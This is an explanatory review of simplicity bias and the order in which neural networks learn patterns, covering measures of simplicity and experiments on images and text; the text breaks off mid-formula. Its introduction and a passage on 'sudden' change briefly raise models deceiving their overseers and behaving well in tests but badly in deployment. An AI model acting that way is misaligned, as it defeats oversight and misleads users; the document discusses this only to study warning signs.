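# Simplicity bias in neural networks: the order in which patterns are learned, and whether dangerous behaviour appears suddenly or gradually

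## What simplicity bias is and how simplicity is measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to learn or prefer simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour gets nearly every picture right, apart from the polar bears, while a rule based on shape would do better but is harder to express. Researchers first studied simplicity bias to explain why very large networks make good predictions. It is also relevant to whether dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee a model, would grow gradually during training or appear within a short stretch of it. If networks acquire complex behaviour only after simpler behaviour, there might be some warning. How much warning depends partly on what "simple" means, and researchers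 use the word in several conflicting ways.

### Training, parameters and functions

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the outputs match a set of examples, by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step. When each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The initialisation is the set of parameter values at the start of training, which are usually random. Developers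 also save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, so they can later examine the network as it was at those moments.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses a model small enough to follow by hand. The model has two parameters, a and b, and outputs their product. The target is 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². If training starts at a = 1 and b = 6, the output is 6 and the loss is 25. The slope of the loss is 2(ab − 1)b = 60 for a and 2(ab − 1)a = 10 for b. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step takes a to 0.4 and b to 5.9, which lowers the output to 2.36 and the loss to about 1.85. Further steps end near a = 0.17 and b = 5.9, where the product is 1.

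But a = 1 and b = 1 also give a product of 1, as do infinitely many other pairs, and all of these pairs compute the same function. Which pair gradient descent reaches depends on the initialisation and the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.04, it ends on a pair of much smaller numbers. Large networks can also compute the same function with different parameters. For example, one can copy a hidden neuron and split its outgoing weight between the two copies without changing any output. Simplicity bias concerns the function rather than the parameters, and a network with a million parameters may compute a function as simple as a straight line.

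### The random-label puzzle

Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that such networks can fit even random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks on the result, leaving the other settings unchanged. One of them, a small version of the Inception architecture with about 1.65 million parameters, classified every training image correctly whether the labels were real or random. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on real labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, with a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy with random labels. Fitting random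 labels took longer than fitting real ones, but only by a small constant factor.

This result was awkward for classical statistical learning theory, which guarantees good prediction by limiting the set of functions a learner can return. If the set is too small to fit arbitrary labels, then a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that counting only the functions training can reach doesn't solve the problem, because training did reach functions that fit noise. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) also explain little of the accuracy on real labels. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues switched both off, test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) seems right to conclude that explanations based only on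 the architecture are usually too weak, and that one must also consider the data and the algorithm.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) shows how many functions can fit the same training data. Functions that take seven bits and return one bit have 128 possible inputs. If a network learns the right answers for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) match those answers and differ from one another on the other 64 inputs. A learner that picked uniformly among these functions would do no better than guessing on the inputs it hadn't seen. Trained networks do much better when the target function is simple, so something must favour some of these functions over others. A preference for simple functions is a prominent candidate.

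Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explains less than it appears to. Theorems connect the size of a set of functions to good prediction, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of none that connects the simplicity of a single function to it. The account therefore also has to assume that the patterns in real data are simple in the same sense. Mingard and colleagues concede that, averaged over all possible targets, a learner that prefers simple functions does no better than any other, and their own networks did poorly on very complex targets. The objection weakens the claim that simplicity fully explains good prediction, but it doesn't bear on the empirical question of whether networks prefer simple functions.

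### Order of learning and choice of solution

The term "simplicity bias" is used for two different claims. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) use "dynamical simplicity bias" to mean that networks learn increasingly complex solutions over time, with simple patterns learned before complex ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) instead uses the term for a tendency to prefer simple functions "even before training". This second usage belongs with the simplicity prior, the claim that among functions that fit the data, simple ones are more likely to be the final solution.

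Mingard and colleagues define the prior exactly. They draw all of a network's parameters at random, as at initialisation, record which function the network computes, and repeat. The probability P(f) is the share of draws that produce the function f. For networks with seven-bit inputs, they made 100 million draws, without any training. Data can be included by keeping only the draws that fit the examples and looking at which functions remain.

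Each claim can hold without the other. A linear network has layers of parameters with no nonlinear function between them, so it can only multiply its input by a matrix. Given enough varied examples, exactly one matrix minimises the squared error, and successful training ends there whether or not that matrix is simple, so a prior that favours simple functions cannot change the result. Yet Zhang, Saxe and Latham show that a two-layer linear network with small initial parameters learns the components of this matrix in turn, starting with the one that most strongly links input to output, provided the strengths differ. Conversely, a learner could draw random parameters until one draw happens to fit every example. If P(f) favours simple functions, this learner will usually end with a simple one, but it has no order of learning because a single draw produces the whole solution. Ordinary training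 sits between these extremes. Experiments on images and text do find an order of learning, and theorists have proposed several mechanisms for it.

A prior measured on random parameters may also not describe the networks that training produces. Das and colleagues trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR10 from initial parameters of different sizes, using SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128. Every setting reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial parameters to 58.6% with the largest. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter, the spread shrank to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of SGD removed it. The experiment measured accuracy, not simplicity, so it doesn't show how much of a preference for simple functions survived training. But it does make it unsafe to infer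 what the trained network will be like from the initial prior.

### What the measures count

Neither claim means much until "simple" is defined. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the notion "remains vague", and Das and colleagues still found "several inequivalent notions" in the literature in 2026. Five kinds of measure appear repeatedly.

One measure of simplicity is closeness to a linear function. A linear classifier separates its inputs with a single flat boundary, and researchers can measure how much of a network's behaviour the best such classifier reproduces. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which a linear classifier largely accounted for a network's predictions at the start of training. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. A classifier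 needs one piece if a single point separates two classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

Frequency describes how rapidly a function's output varies as its input changes. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and it is simple in this sense when slow waves make up most of the sum. For inputs made of bits, researchers often use sensitivity, which *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) presents as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. The sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and averaging this number over all inputs gives the function's average sensitivity.

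*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) defines simplicity in terms of the data instead, by the order of the statistics a network relies on. The average brightness of a pixel is a first-order statistic, the correlation between two pixels is second-order, and a pattern that appears only when three pixels are considered together is third-order. A preference for low-order statistics is called distributional simplicity bias.

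Effective width is the smallest number of units that could express what the network currently computes. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons with identical incoming weights has an effective width of one. The unit depends on the architecture. Zhang, Saxe and Latham count attention heads in attention models and kernels (small reusable filters) in convolutional networks. In linear networks, effective width is the rank of the matrix, meaning the number of independent directions it uses. In networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, it is the number of kinks in the function.

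The last kind is description length, the size of the shortest complete description of a function. Nobody can compute the true minimum in general, so researchers estimate it by compression. Mingard and colleagues write out a network's answers to all 128 inputs as a string of zeros and ones and apply a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which looks for repetition. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) also uses the length of a minimised logical expression, and entropy, which depends only on how evenly the string is split between zeros and ones. Entropy is a weak substitute for description length because the string 0101… has the highest possible entropy even though it compresses to almost nothing.

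*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) adds the number of bits needed to describe a function to the number needed to correct its errors. Suppose a crude rule takes 10 bits to describe and needs 0.1 bits of correction per example, while an exact rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no correction. The crude rule has the shorter total below 9,900 examples, and the exact rule has the shorter total above that. On this account, the amount of data determines when a more complex rule gives the shorter total, which is a different matter from how long the network has trained.

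*Neural Redshift* (2024) computes several such measures on the same networks and notes that their scales have no comparable units. The measures can also rank functions in opposite orders. For example, parity returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 if it is even. For three bits, with the inputs in counting order, the outputs are 01101001. Flipping any bit of any input changes the output, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity, and *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) describes it as "maximally nonlinear". Yet one short sentence is enough to describe parity for any number of bits. A function whose outputs are chosen by coin flips is usually less sensitive, because flipping an input bit changes the output only about half the time, but it usually needs a much longer description.

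| Function of ten bits | Average sensitivity | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last bit | 1 | One short rule |
| Parity | 10 | One short rule |
| Random table of answers | About 5 | About 1,024 bits |

Parity is more complex than noise when measured by sensitivity, but nearly as simple as copying a bit when measured by description length. Gradient descent tends to follow the sensitivity ranking here, in that parity is hard for it to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls parity over a subset of the bits a canonical hard case for gradient-based learning, and attributes the difficulty to the fact that parity does not break down into lower-order correlations. If one bit in the subset is missing, the others give no information about the answer.

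Some of the measures also depend on a choice of language. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a function can be short in one encoding and long in another. Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem, because the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, yet for any number of suitably placed points, some value of α fits any labelling of them. Effective width similarly depends on the activation function. One neuron that computes a cosine can express parity exactly, since cos(πk) is 1 when the number of ones, k, is even and −1 when it is odd, whereas ReLU neurons that take k as input need a kink at every count between the lowest and the highest. Anyone who argues that a behaviour is too complex for a network to learn early, or simple enough to be a likely end point, therefore needs to say which measure of simplicity they are using.

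### Sudden on which axis

"Sudden" also needs a careful definition, because a change can be sudden over training steps, across model sizes, between successive releases, or in the move from testing to deployment. Evidence about one of these kinds of change does not establish whether another is sudden.

Within a single training run, a phase transition is a change in behaviour or internal structure that happens quickly compared with the time before and after it. The loss curves that Zhang, Saxe and Latham study are a clear example, with long plateaus and rapid drops. A gradual change can also look sudden if checkpoints are too far apart. If a developer saves one every 1,000 steps, a behaviour that develops steadily over 300 steps will look like a jump.

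Each point on the model-size axis is a separate network, usually examined at the end of training. A skill may be missing from one network and present in a larger one even though the larger one learned it gradually. Size can also change the course of training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that adding heads to a simplified form of attention, a core component of language models, shortened the plateaus, while adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Abrupt steps in a small model are therefore weak evidence that a large one will have equally abrupt steps.

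People outside a company mostly see its released models. Size, data and training method may all change between releases, so a trait that grew gradually during development can seem to appear suddenly. Comparing two releases also won't reveal an abrupt transition halfway through a training run if both models come from the end of training.

A network's behaviour can change between testing and deployment even if its parameters stay the same, because it may receive inputs that the testers never tried. A model could learn gradually, over the whole of training and with a smooth loss curve, to behave well in tests and badly in use, and its users would still encounter the bad behaviour without warning.

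## What networks learn first: experiments on images and text

### Output frequencies

A network can lower its loss before it uses its input, by giving the same well-chosen answer every time. If 70% of the photographs in a training set show cats, a constant answer of "70% cat" does better than a random one. The best constant answer is called the optimal constant solution, and for squared error it is the average of the training targets. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks tend to learn this solution first.

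In one experiment, researchers trained convolutional networks on eight classes of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. Each class had several correct labels arranged in a hierarchy, with labels at the top applying to many classes and labels at the bottom to few. Early in training, the networks gave nearly the same output for every digit, and this output moved close to the average of the targets. The outputs for different digits separated only later. The same happened with CIFAR10 photographs, with pictures of faces and with other loss functions.

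One cause is the bias term, a constant that a network adds to its calculations (unrelated to simplicity bias). Take a one-layer linear network with eight possible inputs. Each input has its own weight, and all eight share one bias term, which is added to the output. An error on one input changes both that input's weight and the bias term. If all the outputs start too low, the eight corrections to the bias term add up, and the average error shrinks nine times as fast as the differences in error between inputs. The network therefore gets close to the average answer before it learns how the answers differ between inputs.

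Rubruck and colleagues proved a version of this for deep linear networks, under symmetry conditions on the data, and it holds even if the bias terms start at zero. Linear networks without bias terms skipped the constant phase when the inputs were uncorrelated. Convolutional networks without bias terms still went through it on pictures of digits, because what the pictures have in common acts like a bias term. The phase disappeared when the researchers put each class of digit in a separate region of a larger image, so that classes no longer overlapped.

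Human volunteers made similar mistakes when they spent three days learning to match planets with sets of plants, using the same hierarchy of labels. Early on, they chose the labels at the top of the hierarchy too often, as they would if they were relying on how common each label was. A second group of volunteers did the same. The comparison with networks is only qualitative, and the experiment doesn't show whether people and networks make these mistakes for the same reason.

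### Near-linear classifiers

Once a network starts to use its inputs, some examples are much easier to learn than others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST for one epoch (one pass through the training set) from each of 100 random initialisations. They checked how often each of 1,000 examples was misclassified. With real digits, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run or misclassified in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, the error rates of different examples varied about as much as chance would predict. If a network stored its examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so the result suggests that early learning picks up patterns that many examples share.

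Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the networks' decisions were. They counted an image as critical if changing each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount could change the predicted class. A high share of critical images means that many boundaries between classes run close to the data. On CIFAR10, the share was much higher for networks trained on noise than for those trained on real data. Adding more examples substantially increased the time needed to fit noise, but had less effect with real data, where a new example often repeats a pattern the network has already learned.

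The order is easiest to see when a dataset contains both regular and noisy examples. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes how Arpit and colleagues trained networks on partly noisy data. Accuracy on held-out examples was high early in training, then dropped rapidly as the networks memorised the noise. This is good evidence that networks learn shared patterns before exceptions, but weaker evidence that they learn simple patterns first, because a pattern can be common without being simple.

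Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested a more specific claim, that a linear classifier accounts for nearly all of a network's early success. It isn't enough to show that the two are equally accurate, since they might be right about different examples. Let Y be the true label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that the network's answer reveals about the label. I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits it reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for is then

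μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

If the network and the linear classifier always agree, I(F;Y|L) is zero and the ratio μ/I(F;Y) is 1. If instead there are two equally common labels, each classifier is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then I(F;Y) is about 0.28 bits, I(F;Y|L) is about 0.18 bits, and the ratio is 0.34. The two classifiers overlap this much simply because both are usually right, so a ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline.

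Nakkiran and colleagues used four binary classification tasks: low versus high digits in MNIST, animals versus objects in CIFAR10, the first five CIFAR10 classes versus the last five, and an artificial task with 100-dimensional inputs. They trained with plain SGD and a small step size to follow the early phase closely. In all four tasks, μ stayed close to I(F;Y) until the network was about as accurate as the linear classifier. At that point, the ratio of μ to I(F;Y) in the task with the first five CIFAR10 classes versus the last five was 0.80, compared with 0.31 for a random classifier that was as informative about the label as the linear one.

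The figure of 0.80 is probably a little high, because several linear classifiers did equally well on this task and the researchers picked the one that best matched the network at the end of the early phase. Such a close match with any linear classifier is still informative. The finding also concerns only agreement on realistic inputs, so the network's own boundary between the classes need not be flat and may be very complex away from the data.

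After the early phase, μ levelled off, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. The network kept what the linear classifier could explain and added to it. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that the network goes on to learn increasingly complex classifiers in this way, with some overlap between the phases.

### Averages, correlations and finer structure

Training can also go through stages even when the complexity of the function stays the same. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained a single neuron to separate two classes of points. A single neuron can only draw a straight boundary, so its function was as close to linear at the end of training as at the beginning. The direction of the boundary changed, and so did the statistics of the data that the neuron relied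 on.

At first the neuron's weights pointed along m, the difference between the average positions of the two classes. They then turned towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely spread. Finally, fourth-order statistics moved the boundary towards the best possible line. The neuron thus used averages first, then covariances, then higher-order statistics, an order called the distributional simplicity bias.

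The mathematics for a single neuron doesn't carry over readily to larger networks, so Refinetti and colleagues built imitations of CIFAR10, which they call clones. For the crudest of the main clones, they calculated each class's average image and the covariances between its pixels (the first- and second-order statistics), then drew new images from a Gaussian distribution with the same statistics. A Gaussian has no further structure, so these images lose everything else about the class. Two better clones came from image generators. One used Wasserstein GANs (networks trained to produce realistic samples), one for each class. The other used a diffusion model, and a separate classifier labelled its images.

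Next, they trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, on the real CIFAR10 and on each clone, starting from the same initial parameters. They tested every network on real CIFAR10 images throughout training. While a network trained on a clone is as accurate as the one trained on real images, the information missing from the clone has not yet improved accuracy. That information starts to help at roughly the step where the two accuracies diverge.

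| Training images | What they share with CIFAR10 | Steps before the accuracies part |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clone | Averages and covariances of each class | About 50 |
| Wasserstein GAN clone | The same, and some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Diffusion-model clone | More of the higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

The same order appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also appeared in a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, although that network learned faster. The effect therefore does not require random initial parameters.

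The clones are less exact above the second order, because no distribution can match the first three orders of CIFAR10's statistics and have nothing beyond them. The two better clones are more realistic than the Gaussian one, but they don't stop at a particular order, and their third-order statistics probably differ somewhat from those of CIFAR10. Refinetti and colleagues infer from the long agreement between the curves that networks use only part of the third-order information at that stage. Two networks with equal accuracy may also be right about different images, a problem Nakkiran and colleagues used mutual information to avoid. The experiment strongly supports the claim that networks learn averages and covariances first, but gives weaker support for a strict order after that.

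*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reversed the design by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. The researchers edited images so that the averages and covariances of their pixels matched a different class. An aeroplane might get the pixel statistics of a bird but largely keep its shape. After about 1,000 steps, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, assigned more than 40% of these images to the new class, compared with 10% for random guessing. In another test, the researchers generated images with the right low-order statistics and as little other structure as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier on images that matched only first-order statistics than on images that also matched second-order ones.

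Accuracy on these artificial images later fell, often to below 10%. This is compatible with the finding that networks keep the patterns a linear classifier can learn, because the two experiments used different images. On real photographs, low-order statistics and finer structure usually indicate the same class, so a network can still classify them correctly after it stops relying on low-order statistics alone. The change only shows on images whose finer structure is missing or indicates a different class.

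The same paper offers a rough reason for the order. For a one-dimensional input with mean m, and for a smooth loss function 𝓛, the average loss can be written as a sum:

E[𝓛(x)] = 𝓛(m) + (1/2!)·𝓛″(m)·E[(x − m)²] + (1/3!)·𝓛‴(m)·E[(x − m)³] + …

Each term multiplies a statistic of the data by a number that depends on the network. The factors 1/2!, 1/3! and so on shrink quickly, so high-order statistics have little influence at first unless the network is very sensitive to them. As training changes the network, the higher terms can grow. The argument assumes that the derivatives are well behaved at initialisation, and it motivates the experiments but is not a proof.

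### Word sequences in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most current models learn to predict the next token. In text, n-gram frequencies are the equivalent of low-order statistics. Unigram frequencies measure how common each token is, bigram frequencies how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is, and trigram frequencies how common each run of three is. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* proves that the correspondence is exact if tokens are written as strings of zeros and ones and the n-grams may have gaps.

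The best prediction for a language model that ignores its input is the unigram frequencies, so these are the optimal constant solution. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on how behaviour develops in training, describes two relevant findings from 2025. Michaelov and colleagues found that language models' predictions correlate with unigram probabilities very early in training, then with bigram and later trigram probabilities. Chang and Bergen found that models form a bigram subnetwork early in training, a part of the network that predicts the next token from the current one. Biderman and colleagues say that these patterns hold across model sizes and architectures. Chang and Bergen's result is useful because it comes from inside the network and not only from a match between outputs and frequencies.

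The bigram phase is very short. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers counted unigrams and bigrams in the models' training text, used the counts to generate artificial sequences of 2,049 tokens, and measured each checkpoint's loss on these sequences. In a bigram sequence, each token depends only on the one before it. On both unigram and bigram sequences, the loss fell to a low point between about step 64 and step 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. Unigram loss reached its low point first.

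The initial fall in loss is what one would expect from a model learning n-gram frequencies. The lowest possible loss on bigram sequences is the entropy of the bigram model, 2.04 bits per byte of text. A model reaches it only by predicting the bigram probabilities exactly.

The rise comes from the model learning more about real text. Suppose a bigram sequence contains "once upon a". The generator picks the next token from everything that can follow "a". A model that uses only the previous token spreads its probability over the same options and does well. A model that has learned the phrase "once upon a time" puts most of its probability on "time", so its loss is high when another word comes up. The same prediction would lower its loss on real text.

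The researchers speculate that the loss rises because the model forgets, with more sophisticated features displacing the early n-gram statistics, and that larger models are better able to keep both. The rise alone doesn't show this, because a model could keep the bigram statistics but not use them when longer patterns seem to apply. The second fall in loss makes this alternative more plausible for the larger models. At late checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model (after step 8,000 for bigram sequences), the loss decreased from the beginning of a sequence to its end, which suggests that the model was adapting to the odd text as it processed more of it. About 2,000 tokens are far too few to learn how often every pair of tokens occurs, so the model probably still had those statistics from training. In smaller models the loss rose again late in training, which fits forgetting better.

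The researchers repeated the measurements with ten training runs for each of three small models and five for a larger one, and the random seed made very little difference. The loss didn't rise on sequences that matched runs of three or four tokens, although for three tokens it levelled off at about the stage when the unigram and bigram losses rose.

Counting longer runs soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows too quickly. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead used a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With n layers, it can represent interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens. They used models with two, four and six layers to make clones of a text with interactions among at most 3, 9 and 33 tokens. These tokens need not be next to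 each other, so a three-token interaction covers more than a trigram.

To make a clone, they trained one of these limited models to fill in missing words in TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. They then repeatedly replaced individual tokens in 620 real passages with tokens that were likely under the limited model. The three-token clone includes the phrase "He was very hungry lion the with not could play", which keeps some local word order but makes little sense. Finally, they trained a standard four-layer transformer on the original stories and tested it on the clones throughout training.

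For about the first 6,000 steps, the losses on all the clones followed the same curve. The loss on the three-token clone barely changed after 10,000 steps. The loss on the nine-token clone kept falling until about step 30,000, and the loss on the 33-token clone was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave a similar result. So did a small GPT-style model that predicted the next token. Its loss on the low-order clones levelled off within the first 500 steps.

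The total loss of the GPT-style model fell smoothly, so the separate stages only became visible when the researchers tested the model on data made to isolate them. Rende and colleagues warn that the sampling procedure may have left some traces of higher-order structure in the clones, because each clone starts from real text. These traces would tend to make the clones more alike, so they probably don't explain why the clones separate in the expected order.

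### Whether frequent patterns explain the order

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks first learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that the most common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple. Networks would then have no preference for simplicity itself. This would matter for safety, because a complicated behaviour that is useful in a large share of training examples could appear early, without simpler versions coming first as a warning.

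Ordinary text can't easily show whether networks learn some patterns first because they are simple or because they are frequent. A longer sequence of words can never occur more often than a shorter one within it, so "once upon a" can't be more frequent than "upon a". The early learning of the optimal constant solution also fits the frequency account, since every training example contributes to that solution. The results on noisy labels fit too. *Memorization in deep learning* explains that examples with a shared pattern change the parameters in consistent directions, while the changes from noisy examples tend to cancel out. This explanation doesn't require the shared pattern to be simple.

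But frequency can't be the whole explanation. When the correct answer is the parity of some input bits, the rule applies to every training example, yet it is hard to learn with gradient descent. Rende and colleagues also trained their simplified transformers on artificial sequences in which tokens interacted only in groups of four. Every sequence came from the same four-token rule, so no separate, simpler rule was more common. Even so, a three-layer model stayed for a while at the best approximation using pairs of tokens, then at the best one using groups of three, before learning the full rule. The single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied learned averages before covariances, even though both were properties of the same data points.

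The composition of the training data can also determine which of two rules a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" To get this right, a model has to use the hierarchical rule, which means finding the main verb from the sentence's structure. A cruder linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, which produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The researchers chose training questions for which both rules give the same answer, then used sentences like this one to see which rule each model had learned.

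They also had the models copy statements, and varied the kind of statement. Some datasets included statements with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example. Linguists call this centre embedding. When none of the copied statements had centre embedding, the models did not learn the hierarchical rule in any of the 50 training runs, but when all of them had it, the models strongly favoured that rule. The questions were identical in both cases, and every model answered ordinary test questions perfectly.

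This result counts against a fixed preference for the linear rule, but it doesn't establish that frequency determines which rule a model learns. Centre-embedded sentences make short-range statistics less useful, because the number of words between a subject and its verb varies. Tracking the structure of these sentences helps a model predict them, and the model can then use the same structure to form questions. The hierarchical rule may therefore be part of the simplest solution for the whole dataset, even though it is more complex than the linear rule for the questions alone.

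A further experiment by Qin and colleagues shows that the variety of sentence structures affects which rule a model learns, even when the number of examples stays the same. They used 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements each time, and changed only how many different structures the statements contained. With fewer than five structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had been trained on and failed on new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable, and accuracy on the revealing sentences went up and down.

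The order of learning also depended on the data. According to Qin and colleagues, models move gradually from the linear rule to the hierarchical one only when different parts of the data favour different rules. Without that competition, a model learns one of the two directly, so it can learn the hierarchical rule without first learning the linear one. With competition, some runs switched back and forth between the rules while their accuracy on ordinary test data stayed stable, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the changes.

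An experiment would have to vary frequency and simplicity independently to separate their effects. Suppose a network receives four numbers and must return 1 or −1. In some examples, the first number is 1 or −1, the other three are zero, and the answer is the first number. In the rest, the first number is zero, the other three are each 1 or −1 at random, and the answer is their product, which is parity in another notation. Both rules are always right where they apply, and the experimenter can choose how often each one applies.

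If only a rule's frequency matters, networks should learn the two rules at the same time when each covers half of the examples, and learn the product rule first when it covers more. If simplicity matters, they should learn to copy first in an even split. But the product rule has eight possible inputs and the copying rule has two, so in an even split each product input appears only a quarter as often as each copying input. With 80% products and 20% copies, every input is equally common, at 10% each. If networks still learned to copy first, neither the frequency of the rule nor the frequency of its individual inputs could explain it.

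The experimenter could then raise the share of products until networks learned both rules at the same time. The ratio of products to copies at that point would measure how much more common the complex rule must be to be learned as early as the simple one. A similar test would work for language models. The experimenter would insert two kinds of invented words into ordinary text, those that determine the next word on their own and those that do so only in combination, and would control how often each kind appeared.

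## Why smooth patterns are fitted faster than detailed ones

When two patterns are equally common in the data, gradient descent may learn one first because it varies more slowly. Networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying parts, which researchers call spectral bias or the frequency principle. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the target varies as the input changes, not how often a pattern occurs. For very wide networks, a short formula predicts the order in which these parts are learned and how long each takes.

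### Slow and fast waves

A function can be written as a sum of sine waves. Each wave has a frequency k, which is the number of cycles it completes over the range of inputs, and an amplitude, which is its height. Low-frequency waves give the function its broad shape, and high-frequency waves add detail. The Fourier transform calculates the amplitude of each wave, so researchers can apply it to a network's output during training to see which waves the network has fitted. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns sin(x) + sin(2x). Its output is close to sin(x) early in training, and the sin(2x) wave appears later.

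In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a target made of ten waves, and it fitted the low frequencies first. The waves had frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. Training ran for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced samples of the target. Every step used all 200 samples, so random batches could not affect the order in which the network learned the frequencies.

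The network fitted the slower waves first even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave then contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest, so the network wasn't simply reducing the largest error first. Differences in how common the patterns were can't explain the order either, because all ten waves ran through the whole dataset.

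For images, frequency can mean two things. The frequency of an image describes how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Spectral bias concerns the frequency of the network's response, which is how much the output changes when the input image changes slightly. To measure spectral bias, Xu and colleagues computed, for each training image, an average of all the training labels that gave more weight to similar images. This average is the slowly varying part of the target, and the rest of the label is the rapidly varying part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and tracked the relative error in each part.

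On MNIST and CIFAR10, the error in the slow part fell much faster. This held for a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and the larger convolutional network VGG16. Slow variation also makes up most of the target in these datasets, so this experiment separates the effects of frequency and amplitude less well than the one with ten waves, where Rahaman and colleagues could control the amplitudes.

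Rahaman and colleagues also added wave-shaped noise to the labels in an MNIST task. Low-frequency noise made the network's predictions on held-out images worse. With high-frequency noise, the error on held-out images fell early in training, when the network had learned the real labels but not yet the noise, and then rose.

Not every step-by-step method fits low frequencies first. Xu and colleagues solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, with a neural network and with the Jacobi method, a classical procedure that repeatedly corrects an approximate solution. The network fitted the low frequencies first, while the Jacobi method started with the high ones. The order must therefore come from something about networks and how they share parameters between inputs.

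### The mechanism in very wide networks

In a very wide network, each parameter needs to move only slightly for the output to change substantially, because so many parameters contribute. Theorists can then approximate the network as

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here x is the input, θ is the list of parameters, θ₀ is the list of their initial values, and ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x changes as each parameter changes. The approximation is linear in the parameters, but it can be a complicated function of the input.

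A training step that corrects the output for one input also changes the outputs for others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, measures this influence. For two inputs x and x′, it is
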